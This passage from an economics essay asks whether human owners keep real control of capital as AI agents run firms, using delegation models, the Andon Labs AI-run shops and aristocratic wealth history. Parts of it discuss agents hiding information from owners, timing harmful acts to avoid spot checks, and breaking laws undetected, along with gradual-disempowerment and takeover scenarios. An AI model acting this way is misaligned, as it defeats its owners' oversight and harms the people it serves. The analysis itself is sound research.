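Suppose her effort costs $E^2/2$. With the ordinary agent, she would choose $E = 0.6$, as in the table. With the better agent, the same effort would leave her with 0.78 after costs, while cutting $E$ to 0.05 would leave her with about 0.91. (The best $E$ for her would be about 0.10.) So once a good agent is available, a self-interested owner will stop making most of the decisions.

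Agency costs, counted roughly as her effort plus the amount by which she misses her best outcome, would also fall, from 0.42 to 0.09. An economist who measured only how well agents serve their owners would report a large improvement.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent also responds to the owner, working harder to find good projects when she investigates less, because she is then less likely to overrule him. This may not carry over to AI agents, whose diligence presumably depends more on their training than on the chance of being overruled. But the model's account of the owner's behavior requires only that the agent, human or AI, be well informed and fairly well aligned with her interests.

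Shared ownership is one of several other conditions that can increase an agent's real authority. If two partners split the profit equally, each gains only half as much from being informed and can hope that the other will investigate. With the ordinary agent and the same cost of effort, each partner would be informed with probability 0.23, so the chance that at least one is informed would fall from 0.6 to 0.41. Aghion and Tirole show that the effect depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises, and that more owners sometimes mean more monitoring.

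Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, each day spent checking the proposal loses a day's profit, so the owner checks it quickly or not at all. An owner with many subordinates also has less time for each. Aghion and Tirole find that she can benefit from taking on more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because each will show more initiative if he knows she is too busy to interfere.

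### Millidge's point of no return

Beren Millidge, the AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, applies this kind of reasoning to an economy in which AI systems run companies. He expects the human share of capital to shrink for separate reasons, but he thinks people could lose control well before then. In his view, investors already have little power over the managers of companies they own. The managers care about one company, while an investor with an index fund has a small stake in hundreds and little reason to study any of them. Much of what matters inside a company is also hard for outsiders to understand. Investors' control is therefore mostly limited to stopping the worst abuses.

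Millidge expects all of this to get worse when AI agents run companies. The agents would be faster and better informed than the people overseeing them, and would coordinate better with one another. They would also work in new industries that human investors would find especially hard to follow. He concludes that the practical point of no return might come long before AI systems owned more than people.

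Each part of the argument has a counterpart in Aghion and Tirole's model. An investor in an index fund is one of very many owners, an unfamiliar industry is harder to become informed about, and faster business makes decisions more urgent. The model therefore supports Millidge's claim that owners could keep all their rights and still decide very little.

The owner in the model never loses the right to overrule her agent, and she can start investigating again as soon as it is worth the effort, so the model doesn't support the claim that owners couldn't return to making decisions. For the loss of control to be permanent, something else would have to change while she wasn't paying attention. For example, she might forget how the business works or come to depend on an AI system that nobody can replace. Owners who took decisions back might also lose out to competitors. Millidge's conclusion seems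 plausible, but it rests on further assumptions of this kind.

AI could also make it easier for owners to stay informed. A shareholder who would never read a 300-page annual report could ask an AI system what the managers had left out. In the model, making it easier for her to become informed would raise $E$ and give her back some real authority. The AI system would itself be a second agent, so the gain would depend on whether it was accurate and independent of the managers.

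### An agent that wants what the owner wants

Someone with an excellent gardener may never choose a plant and still have exactly the garden she wants. Defenders of ownership can say the same about owners who use AI agents. If $\alpha$ is 1, the agent's choices are worth as much to the owner as her own, so she has lost no influence that matters to her. This fits the definition of human direction, which depends on whether outcomes follow what people want, not on who makes the choices.

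The reply covers two kinds of agent. One learns what the owner wants and adjusts when that changes, while the other has fixed goals that happen to match hers. Both make the choices she would have made until she changes her mind, and after that only the first does.

Suppose she does, and an agent with fixed goals keeps choosing projects now worth only 20% of her best option. With the ordinary agent, her payoff before effort falls only from 0.76 to 0.64, because she was making most of the choices herself. With the better agent, it falls from about 0.91 to 0.23, because she had come to rely on it more.

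She could recover by investigating again. Becoming informed would now gain her 0.81, so if investigating were no harder than before, she would raise her chance of being informed from 5% to 81%. But she would first have to realise that the agent had not kept up with her. If years away from the business had also made investigating ten times as hard, she would settle only about 8% of the choices.

The owner might also be wrong about the agent from the start. She may believe that its choices are worth 95% of her best option when they are worth 20%. If the decisions are small and frequent, she should find out fairly soon, because she will lose confidence in the agent if she checks 5 of every 100 choices and dislikes most of them.

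Rare harmful decisions are more worrying. Suppose the agent does what she wants in 999 decisions out of 1,000 and something very harmful in the other one. If she checks a random 5% of all decisions, she will catch, on average, one in 20 of the harmful ones. If the agent could predict which decisions she would check, she might never catch any.

Aghion and Tirole also ask when an agent will share information that makes it easier for the owner to investigate projects. Sharing makes the owner more likely to choose the project herself, so the agent compares what it would get from her choice with what it could expect if she stayed uninformed. In their model, an agent that is informed 95% of the time will help only if the owner's favourite project gives the agent more than 95% of what it would get from its own favourite. A very capable agent may therefore have a reason to keep the owner uninformed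 even if their aims are quite close. An AI system trained to report everything might have no such reason, but the owner would need a way to know that the training had worked.

The reply therefore holds for an agent that keeps up with what its owner wants. Whether a particular AI agent does so depends on the agent, and human ownership of the company is no evidence either way.

### How often do shareholders intervene?

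Shareholders in large companies have delegated most decisions for about a century, so their record gives some evidence of whether owners who rarely make decisions can still step in when they need to.

Owners seldom vote against managers. In *Electing Directors* (2009), Cai, Garner and Walkling found that directors of American companies typically received more than 90% of the votes, even when they or their companies had done badly. This could be the rubber-stamping that Aghion and Tirole describe. However, they also warn that counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates can understate her power, because subordinates may not propose what they expect her to reject. Cai, Garner and Walkling found some evidence that small differences in votes have influence. When directors received fewer votes than usual, their companies were more likely to replace the chief executive and tended to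 pay the chief executive less afterwards.

Activist investors, who buy a modest stake in a company and then campaign for changes, have more direct effects. In *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2008), Brav, Jiang and colleagues found that American hedge funds achieved at least part of what they wanted in about two-thirds of their campaigns, though they seldom sought control of the company. In 2021 a small fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three seats on its board. The fund argued that ExxonMobil was unprepared for a shift away from fossil fuels, and some of the largest index-fund managers voted for its candidates. As in Rockefeller's campaign, one well-informed owner got many inattentive ones to act.

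Boards also force out chief executives for poor results more often than official announcements suggest, because many who resign or retire do so under pressure. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), Jenter and Lewellen estimated that 38% to 55% of departures would not have happened if the company had performed well.

This is fairly good evidence that shareholders have some influence. But most of it concerns profit, which owners can follow through the share price, and an activist fund can expect to make money from its campaign. If people wanted AI-run companies to do something that didn't appear in the accounts, such as leaving land for housing, they would find it harder to notice a failure, and nobody would earn a return by correcting it.

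### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Owners' representatives can fail even when they decide to intervene, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. A non-profit then controlled the company, which developed ChatGPT. The non-profit's directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and the investors, including Microsoft, had no vote.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft soon offered him a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but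 that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

Part of the dispute was about what the board had been told. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, the board had formal authority over the company but heard about its most important product launch no sooner than the public did.

OpenAI's directors made their choice but could not enforce it, because most of the company's value depended on people who were ready to leave. The directors did not lose for lack of information, and in Aghion and Tirole's model an informed owner gets her favourite project. Hart and Moore's theory of ownership explains the outcome better, because in it the right to exclude people from an asset gives an owner little power over them if the asset is worth much less without them.

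The case supports Millidge less than it first appears to, because the people who defeated the board were human employees, using the kind of implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken. An AI workforce couldn't resign, so a board in the same position might enforce its decisions more easily. But enforcing them would be harder if the whole company depended on one AI system that the board couldn't replace.

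### AI in proxy voting

Investors have begun to use AI to decide how to vote their shares. Large asset managers vote on behalf of the savers whose money they invest, and many have relied on advice from two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* describes the two as a near-duopoly whose changes of method have disproportionately influenced vote results. The advisers thus had some of the real authority over votes that formally belonged to the asset managers.

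The position of proxy advisers weakened in 2025. In October, Glass Lewis announced that it would stop issuing its standard voting recommendations in 2027, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against what he called foreign-owned and politically motivated advisers.

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business stopped using outside advisers for votes at American companies and replaced them with its own AI-powered platform, Proxy IQ. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, based on a company memo, reports that JPMorgan claims to be the first major investment firm to do this and that the platform will cover every part of the voting process.

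Accounts differ on how much JPMorgan's Proxy IQ software decides. Torrenzano (2026), in the opinion piece *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, writes that JPMorgan will rely solely on the platform. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, write that it will analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers, which leaves the final decision with people.

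The change could increase human direction or reduce it. JPMorgan's staff may be able to examine companies more closely and vote according to their own views instead of an adviser's. Or they may have too little time to question most recommendations, and would then be approving a machine's choices instead of those of ISS analysts. If each of 3,000 meetings a year had ten items, there would be 30,000 votes, or 1,000 for each member of a staff of 30, many of them in the same few months.

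The savers whose money pays for the shares are even further from the decisions, but most of them never took part in the votes under the old system either. JPMorgan's switch to Proxy IQ did not change who owned the shares, so the human-held share of capital stayed the same. A better indication of who decides would be how often portfolio managers reject the platform's recommendations, and whether they reject bad ones more often. JPMorgan does not appear to have published either figure.

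## Does competition favour owners who stop directing?

Competition may push owners to stop making decisions, even if they want to continue. If firms that leave everything to AI earn more, their owners will have more to reinvest, and a growing part of the economy will belong to people who don't direct it. The human-held share of capital would not show this change, because it would stay at 100% throughout.

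### Selection without a plan

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets select firms by the profits they make, whatever reasoning produced those profits. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look wise although they were lucky. Similarly, owners who delegated out of laziness could end up with most of the world's capital if delegating proved more profitable.

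Suppose two groups of human owners start with equal capital and reinvest everything they earn. Delegators leave all decisions to AI and earn 10% a year. Directing owners approve the important decisions themselves and earn 7%. After $t$ years, the delegators' share of all capital is

$$\frac{1.10^t}{1.10^t + 1.07^t}$$

The last row of the table uses higher returns, as might be possible in a fast-growing automated economy.

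| Delegators' return | Directing owners' return | Years | Delegators' share | Human-held share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 50 | 80% | 100% |
| 10% | 7% | 100 | 94% | 100% |
| 30% | 20% | 20 | 83% | 100% |

At 7% a year, the capital of owners who keep directing still grows about 29-fold in 50 years, even as their share of the total falls from a half to a fifth. In Alchian's account, any firm that makes a profit survives, so these owners could stay in business indefinitely unless competition pushed prices low enough to cause them losses.

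Imitation could shift capital to delegation faster than compounding does. If owners holding 5% of the directed capital switched to delegation every year, the remaining directing owners would hold 12% of all capital after 20 years, compared with 37% if nobody switched.

This depends on the gap in returns. If unsupervised firms lost 3 percentage points a year through errors, fraud or misdirected spending, both groups would earn 7% and their shares would stay constant. If they lost 4 points, the delegators' share would fall to 38% after 50 years.

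Rare failures would be harder to spot. Suppose the delegators all relied on the same AI system, and every 25 years it failed and cost them half their capital. They would hold 66% of the total after 24 years and be back to about 50% a year later. Anyone who compared returns before the failure would have concluded that supervision wasn't worth the money.

The gap is also unlikely to stay constant for decades. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews several models in which firms grow by reinvesting their profits. When prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology, the firms that maximise profit come to dominate. When prices respond to what firms do, the ranking of firms by profit can change as capital moves between them, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Growth also depends on how much owners spend, so delegators who spent 3% of their capital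 every year would grow no faster than directing owners who spent nothing.

### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, applies the selection argument to the whole economy through a story. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. The companies still have boards, but the members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

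Critch, an AI researcher, tells three versions of the story. Companies automate management first in one version and engineering first in another. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose economic importance. The outcome is the same in all three because competition pushes in the same direction whoever takes each step. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one company's AI might not be enough to stop the process.

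Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how supervision might end inside a single firm. People check the AI's work carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct it, they remove the checks to save time. Then they give it broader goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition would also select among the AI agents. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it would tend to earn more.

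Both scenarios are hypothetical, and they leave a gap in the argument. An AI system that served its owners well could run an equally automated firm, trade in the same web and earn just as much. Competition would then favour owners who delegate, without favouring firms that ignore what their owners want.

Some of what owners want costs money. An owner of a chain of warehouses, for example, might want to turn half of them into housing, even though housing earns less. That preference will slow the growth of her capital whether she orders the conversion herself or a loyal AI system works out that she would like it and acts on it.

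GideonF (2025) similarly argues in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* that even if every AI system shut down when asked, organisations that ever shut theirs down might lose out to those that never did. Owners would then keep a veto, but using it would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

The argument that competition favours owners who stop directing is most convincing for owners who want something besides profit. An owner who wants only a high return loses nothing by delegating to an agent that pursues it. Owners who give up profit for a cleaner river or shorter working hours are already at a competitive disadvantage, though most stay in business. AI could increase that disadvantage by widening the gap in returns, or it could speed up the same selection process so that it takes 20 years instead of 50.

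### Firms that pay their owners nothing

If competition punishes whatever slows a firm's growth, it might also punish paying the owners. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, starts from the earnings that all firms together keep for reinvestment:

$$RE = F - wL - (i + \delta)K - g$$

Here $F$ is the value of what the firms produce, $wL$ is wages, $iK$ is the dividends and interest the firms pay to households, $\delta K$ is the wear and tear on the firms' capital, and $g$ is taxes. A lower $i$ leaves firms more money for growth. Pueyo, an ecologist, therefore expects firms that pay profits to households to lose out to firms that have no effective owners or belong to other firms.

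With the earlier numbers, two firms start with equal capital and both earn 10% a year on it. One pays 3% to human shareholders, who spend it, and the other has no owners and keeps everything. They grow at 7% and 10% a year, so after 50 years the ownerless firm has 80% of their combined capital. This time the human-held share falls from 50% to 20%, so someone tracking it would notice.

Pueyo presents this as a thought experiment with almost no political limits on markets and near-perfect technology. A model by Dutta and Radner, which Blume and Easley discuss, lends it some support. In this model, firms that aim to maximise the value of their dividends keep limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt them. Holding on to profits helps a firm survive.

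But a firm with owners can raise money by selling shares to investors, which an ownerless firm cannot do. Companies owned by foundations, such as the one that runs most IKEA shops, have existed for decades without displacing companies that pay shareholders. Pueyo's argument therefore seems more plausible for large, established firms that can pay for their own growth than for new ones that need investors.

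### How much does human approval slow a firm?

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant competitive disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage would depend partly on how much time human approval takes compared with everything else the firm does.

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with several processors, gives a way to estimate this. If a fraction $p$ of a job becomes $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

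$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 5 are spent waiting for a person to approve it. AI speeds up the other 95.

| Speed-up from AI | Hours with approval | Hours without approval | Approval as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 52.5 | 47.5 | 10% |
| 10 times | 14.5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 100 times | 5.95 | 0.95 | 84% |

The firm that keeps approval takes about 11% longer than its rival if AI doubles the speed of work, and more than six times as long if AI makes work 100 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, that firm's project can never be more than 20 times faster than it was, because the 5 hours of approval remain. A company that supervises its AI could therefore be only slightly slower than its rivals for years and then become much slower than them, even though its managers approve work as quickly as before.

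Most businesses have other bottlenecks, however. Suppose 60 of the 100 hours were physical work that AI couldn't speed up, such as waiting for concrete to set. If AI did another 35 hours of the work 100 times faster, the supervised firm would still be only about 8% slower than an unsupervised one. A builder could therefore stay competitive with a human director, though a trading firm perhaps could not.

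Owners can also require approval for fewer projects. If people reviewed only one project in ten, the average approval time per project would fall to half an hour. With the fastest AI in the table, the firm would take about 1.5 times as long as an unsupervised rival. The firm can work on other projects while one awaits approval, so a delay doesn't always reduce its output.

The stock market is one place where approving each decision is too slow to be practical. Pueyo cites an estimate that automated systems determined between half and two thirds of American share trading in the years before 2015. Nobody approves these trades one at a time. People still choose the strategies and set limits on losses, so they direct the trading to some extent, provided that they understand what the limits allow.

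### Do owners who delegate earn more?

Faster firms aren't necessarily more profitable. The best evidence on whether delegation raises profits comes from companies run by people, and it deals more with who manages a firm than with how closely the owners supervise.

In *Inside the Family Firm* (2007), Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues studied Danish companies that replaced their chief executive. Families often choose successors differently when a company is struggling, so simply comparing companies run by relatives with those run by outsiders would be misleading. To estimate the effect of choosing a relative, they used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which affects the chance that a relative takes over but presumably not how well the company would otherwise do. Choosing a relative reduced operating profit as a share of assets by at least 4 percentage points.

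This is about the size of the gap in the worked example, and it suggests that owners can lose a lot by keeping management in the family. But the families that hired outsiders could still question and dismiss them. The study therefore measures the benefit of hiring a better manager, not the benefit of no longer checking what the manager does, which the selection argument depends on. Danish families also kept choosing relatives, so competition had evidently not eliminated the practice.

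Most of the evidence on AI is reported by companies about themselves. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed nearly 2,000 people in mid-2025 for *The state of AI in 2025*. Of these, 23% worked for organisations that were expanding their use of AI agents in at least one part of the business. 39% said AI had had any effect on their organisation's operating profit, and most of them put the effect at less than 5%.

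The roughly 6% of respondents who reported the largest gains were more likely than others to be expanding their use of agents and to have rules about when a person must check an AI system's output. If anything, this is evidence against the idea that firms profit by giving up supervision, although well-run companies may be better at both profiting and supervising. Surveys like this cannot separate the effect of using AI from the effect of leaving it unsupervised.

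### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, has gone further than most companies by putting agents in charge of real shops. In April 2026 it gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna handles the bank account, orders, prices and staff schedules. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months about $60,000 was left and the shop had taken in around $20,000, roughly what it cost to run the AI.

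Luna made some odd decisions, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes how Luna had to be reminded of a policy it had written before it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

It isn't clear that Luna, the store's AI, was in charge. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions, and a clerk who said it was almost as if he ran the shop himself. If Luna wasn't in charge, the trial is weaker evidence about full delegation than its publicity suggests.

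A second agent, Mona, has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026 on a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in less than a month Mona had spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up, and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Mona arranged permits and suppliers competently, but ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited memory, which made it forget earlier orders. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café was still losing money in November. On most days it made fewer than 10 sales, and the AI often cost at least as much as the café took in.

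These trials have no comparison shop with a human manager, and many new cafés run by people lose money too. *KiranaBench* (2026) provides a comparison, but only in a 30-day simulation of a neighbourhood shop. A simple script that followed sensible rules made a profit of 103,434 rupees, while the best AI model averaged 13,683. With no manager at all, the shop lost 114,995 rupees, and two models did worse than that because they kept ordering goods they couldn't sell. The models included Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, but apparently none of the strongest commercial systems.

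Luck made a large difference in the simulation. Gemma 4's monthly results ranged from a profit of 37,226 rupees to a loss of 40,762. An owner who saw only one month might have handed over the shop or taken it back depending on which month it was.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is more optimistic. In June he told Fortune (2026) that the AI running his company's vending business had improved over a year and that he didn't think people could do much better. He has a commercial interest in this view because Andon Labs has begun offering its platform to others who want AI to run their organisations. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) reports that the founders think the idea of keeping humans in the loop is an illusion that won't last as AI spreads.

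So far, the public trials show no advantage from full delegation. An owner who relied on agents like Luna would be losing capital. But better models could soon overcome weaknesses like forgetting old orders, so the results are a poor guide to what delegation will earn in five years. According to etailment, Petersson also said that more ruthless models made more money in Andon Labs' tests, which bears on Hendrycks's argument.

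A better experiment, which nobody appears to have published, would put the same AI system in charge of many similar firms, require human approval in half of them, and run long enough to include some serious failures.

### What could protect owners who keep directing

Even if unsupervised firms became more productive, legal and commercial pressures could take away the advantage. In the worked example, anything that cost delegators an extra 3% of their capital a year would be enough.

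Liability is one such cost. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If courts treat AI agents the same way, owners will pay for mistakes that a human check might have caught. Limited liability weakens the incentive to keep such checks, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. An owner could divide a risky business among many small companies and let any that got into trouble go bankrupt.

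Insurers have a reason to demand supervision, since they would pay for many of these mistakes. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and other large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude claims related to AI. If insurance for unsupervised firms were expensive or unavailable, many owners would keep a person in charge. That incentive would last only while insurers believed that human checks prevented losses. If they found from their records that firms without such checks had fewer claims, they might charge extra for human involvement.

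Customers may also prefer a business with people in charge. The Stockholm café tells customers that an AI runs it, and few people go there. Distrust may have little to do with this, since the entrance may be easy to miss and one visitor walked past it twice. A preference for human judgement seems more likely to matter for doctors or schools than for cafés.

Regulation could remove the competitive pressure to drop human approval. Alchian compares competition to a race that the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. If every firm in a market had to keep human approval, none would lose business to a rival that had dropped it. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that firms use to hire or dismiss staff. That would presumably cover what Mona does in Stockholm. Such a rule protects directing owners only where it applies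 to their competitors, so firms that sell abroad could still lose to unsupervised rivals elsewhere, as happens to the stricter countries in Critch's third version.

Some owners will also accept a lower return in exchange for control. A family that owns its company outright can do this as long as the company makes a profit. Pension funds have less freedom, because the law generally requires them to act in their members' financial interests. Listed companies face even more pressure, because the activist investors who now campaign against poor management could campaign against requiring human approval if they thought it was lowering the share price.

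## Would the human-held share of capital itself stay high?

When owners who delegate decisions about their capital grow richer faster than owners who direct it themselves, capital only moves from some people to others. The human-held share falls only if capital reaches a holder that is not human and does not act for humans. Beren Millidge expects this to happen even if people own everything at the start and nobody takes anything from them by force. If he is right, people could at least see from the falling share that something had changed, though perhaps too late. The share would be most misleading if it stayed high while people lost control of what they owned.

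### Four reasons to expect a decline

Millidge compares people in an AI-run economy to Europe's landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, dominated politics and had the money to invest in factories and railways, yet they lost their leading position within 100 to 200 years. Besides the difficulty of controlling managers, he gives four reasons why human owners might lose theirs too.

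One reason the human-held share might fall is that the form of capital changes. Capital used to mean mostly farmland, which produced a fairly predictable income. Factories were riskier but could earn more and grow much faster, so industrialists who started with far less overtook the landowners. AI could likewise create valuable assets that nobody owns today.

Millidge thinks the obvious remedy, investing in everything, is impossible in practice. Index funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones, some of which fund their own growth and never need outside investors. *Earnings Growth* (Bernstein and Arnott, 2003) found that stock prices and dividends grew 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy in the 20th century, because new enterprises produced part of the economy's growth. At that rate, if an investor spent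 her dividends, her holdings would halve relative to the economy in about 35 years. Reinvesting the dividends could make up the difference. Other people owned the new enterprises, so this dilution did not reduce the human-held share.

Millidge also expects capital owners to lose some value to whoever creates it. Suppose a woman owns three identical warehouses, and three AI-run businesses could earn 50, 80 and 120 a year from them before rent. If she knew these figures, she could charge each business the full amount and collect 250. If she has to set one rent without knowing what each business can afford, she does best by charging 80. She then collects 160 from two businesses, and the most productive one keeps 40. Feudal landlords lost little this way, because they knew roughly what a field would yield and their tenants had few alternatives. They knew much less about what a factory could earn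 on the same land.

The last argument is that growth dilutes old holdings. If new holders capture some of the value created in each round of growth, they can reinvest it and capture more in the next. Faster growth speeds up this process. The original owners may become much richer while their share of the total shrinks towards zero.

### How fast would dilution work?

Millidge illustrates dilution with a leak of 1% per round, but the result depends on what the 1% is a percentage of. If AI holders receive 1% of all human-held capital each round, the human share after $n$ rounds is $0.99^n$, which falls to half after 69 rounds. If they receive 10% each round, the share falls to half after about 7.

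Now suppose all capital grows by 10% a round and AI holders receive 1% of the return on human capital. People start with 100 and earn 10, of which 0.1 goes to AI holders. They then have 109.9 out of 110, so their share has fallen by about 0.09%. At this rate, their share takes about 760 rounds to halve.

In general, if capital grows at rate $g$ and a fraction $\lambda$ of the return on human capital leaks, the human share after $n$ rounds is

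$$h_n = \left(1 - \frac{g\lambda}{1+g}\right)^n$$

The table gives the number of rounds needed to halve the human share, assuming that both groups reinvest everything and earn the same return.

| Growth per round | 1% of the return leaks | 10% leaks | 50% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,379 | 238 | 47 |
| 10% | 762 | 76 | 15 |
| 100% | 138 | 14 | 2.4 |

The two calculations differ so much because one subtracts the leak from everything people own and the other subtracts it only from what they have just earned. With 10% growth, losing 1% of the stock is the same as losing 11% of the return. Millidge's argument about value creation fits the second calculation better, since a business that keeps part of its earnings does not reduce the landlord's existing wealth.

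A 1% leak from returns would therefore hardly matter. It would take 762 rounds of 10% growth to halve the human share, and by then the economy would be more than $10^{31}$ times its original size, which is presumably impossible. But Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. If AI holders captured the rest, the human share would halve in 15 rounds or fewer at the same growth rate. Millidge offers no data for his estimate, however, and today's new owners are people.

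The calculation also changes if AI holders earn more than people do, as Mowshowitz expects. Suppose AI holders begin with 1% of capital and earn 20% a round while people earn 10%. The AI holders would own half of all capital after 53 rounds, even if no more capital leaked to them.

Taxes could stop the decline. If people lose 1% of their capital each round, and a government they control collects 3% of AI-held capital each round, the human share settles at 75%. At that point people lose 1% of their 75% and gain 3% of the AIs' 25%, and both amounts equal 0.75% of all capital. The share stays there only if people keep the political power to collect the tax.

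### What happened to the aristocracy?

Economic historians have measured how fast noble wealth declined in several countries. In *The Wealth of the Richest*, Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues (2017) use Swedish court inventories of dead people's property to estimate that nobles, less than 0.5% of the population, held 29% of private wealth in 1750, 10% in 1850 and 5% in 1900. They consider their 1800 figure of 8% unreliable. The journal version, *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society* (2019), gives the same figures for 1750 and 1900.

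On average, the Swedish nobles' share halved about every 60 years. In Paris, according to an older study that Bengtsson and colleagues cite, the share fell from 30% in 1847 to 15% in 1911. Both shares shrank by a little over 1% a year, close to the faster of the two 1% calculations.

If we assume for illustration that total wealth grew by about 2% a year, more than half of the growth on noble wealth must have gone to others. If the same fraction of growth went to others, a group's share would halve in about 13 years in an economy growing by 10% a year, and in about 5 years at 30%. These figures are rough because the Swedish estimates rest on about 200 nobles for each date. The richest noble in the 1750 sample had 35 times the average noble's wealth, so a single fortune can noticeably change the result.

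The Swedish figures only partly fit Millidge's explanation. Most of the fall came before 1850, when Sweden had little modern industry. In that period, peasant farmers' share of wealth rose from 33% to 49%, a larger gain than the urban middle class made. From 1850 to 1900, the middle class's share rose from 31% to 57%, which is closer to Millidge's account of new capital overtaking old.

Evidence from Paris supports his explanation better. Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2006), in *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy*, found that aristocrats' share of the largest estates was rising until 1857, then declined as industrial and financial fortunes grew. Politics mattered there too. In Piketty's chart *パリ遺産における貴族の割合, 1780-1910年*, nobles' share of the top 0.1% of Paris inheritances fell from 50% to 25% between 1780 and 1810, a period that includes the French Revolution. The share recovered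 to 40–45% under the restored monarchy, then dropped to about 10% by the end of the nineteenth century.

Some heirs moved into new assets. Sweden's lower nobility held 23% of its wealth in loans, shares and other investments in 1750 and 53% in 1900. The higher nobility instead raised the proportion it held in rural property from 37% to 69%, and went from about three times as rich as the lower nobility to about five times as rich. Land prices roughly quadrupled between 1850 and 1900, while consumer prices rose by 29%. Bengtsson and colleagues suggest that many lower nobles bought shares because they couldn't get the large estates.

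Holding on to the old form of capital was therefore not always a mistake. In an AI-run economy, land and energy might also keep their value if everyone needed them and nobody could easily make more. But this would not guarantee their owners a large share of total wealth. In Belgium, land fell from 60% of national wealth in 1846 to 20% in 1913, even though nobles remained part of the economic elite.

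British peers kept their fortunes for longer. Bond and Morton (2022), in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, re-examined the older view that living as landowners and disdaining commerce ruined them. *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (2023) uses official valuations of the estates of 3,074 peers. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, but peers' wealth did not fall with it. They had probably already moved much of their money out of land, but the valuations don't list individual assets, and the figures exclude land held in family settlements.

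The decline began among peers who inherited after the First World War. The government doubled the top rate of inheritance tax from 20% to 40% in 1920, and peers' wealth then fell roughly in line with that of other rich people. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, peers' average wealth fell from more than £20 million to about £5 million in today's money. Britain also kept giving titles to rich businessmen, which brought new fortunes into the peerage, while Sweden created few nobles after the 1790s.

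The history supports Millidge's claim that a group can own most of an economy and lose that position within a few generations, while many of its members stay rich. It gives less support to the idea that new kinds of capital were the main cause. Taxes and political change caused much of the decline in Britain, where the people who gained from them could vote. AI systems without votes would need some other way to influence tax policy.

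### Where would AI systems keep the money?

Everyone who gained from the aristocracy's decline could own property, but AI systems currently can't. In the warehouse example, the 40 that the most productive business keeps belongs to its human owners, who may be richer than the landlord expected. The leaked value would stay in the human-held share unless an AI system held it through an ownerless company or a crypto wallet that nobody else could open.

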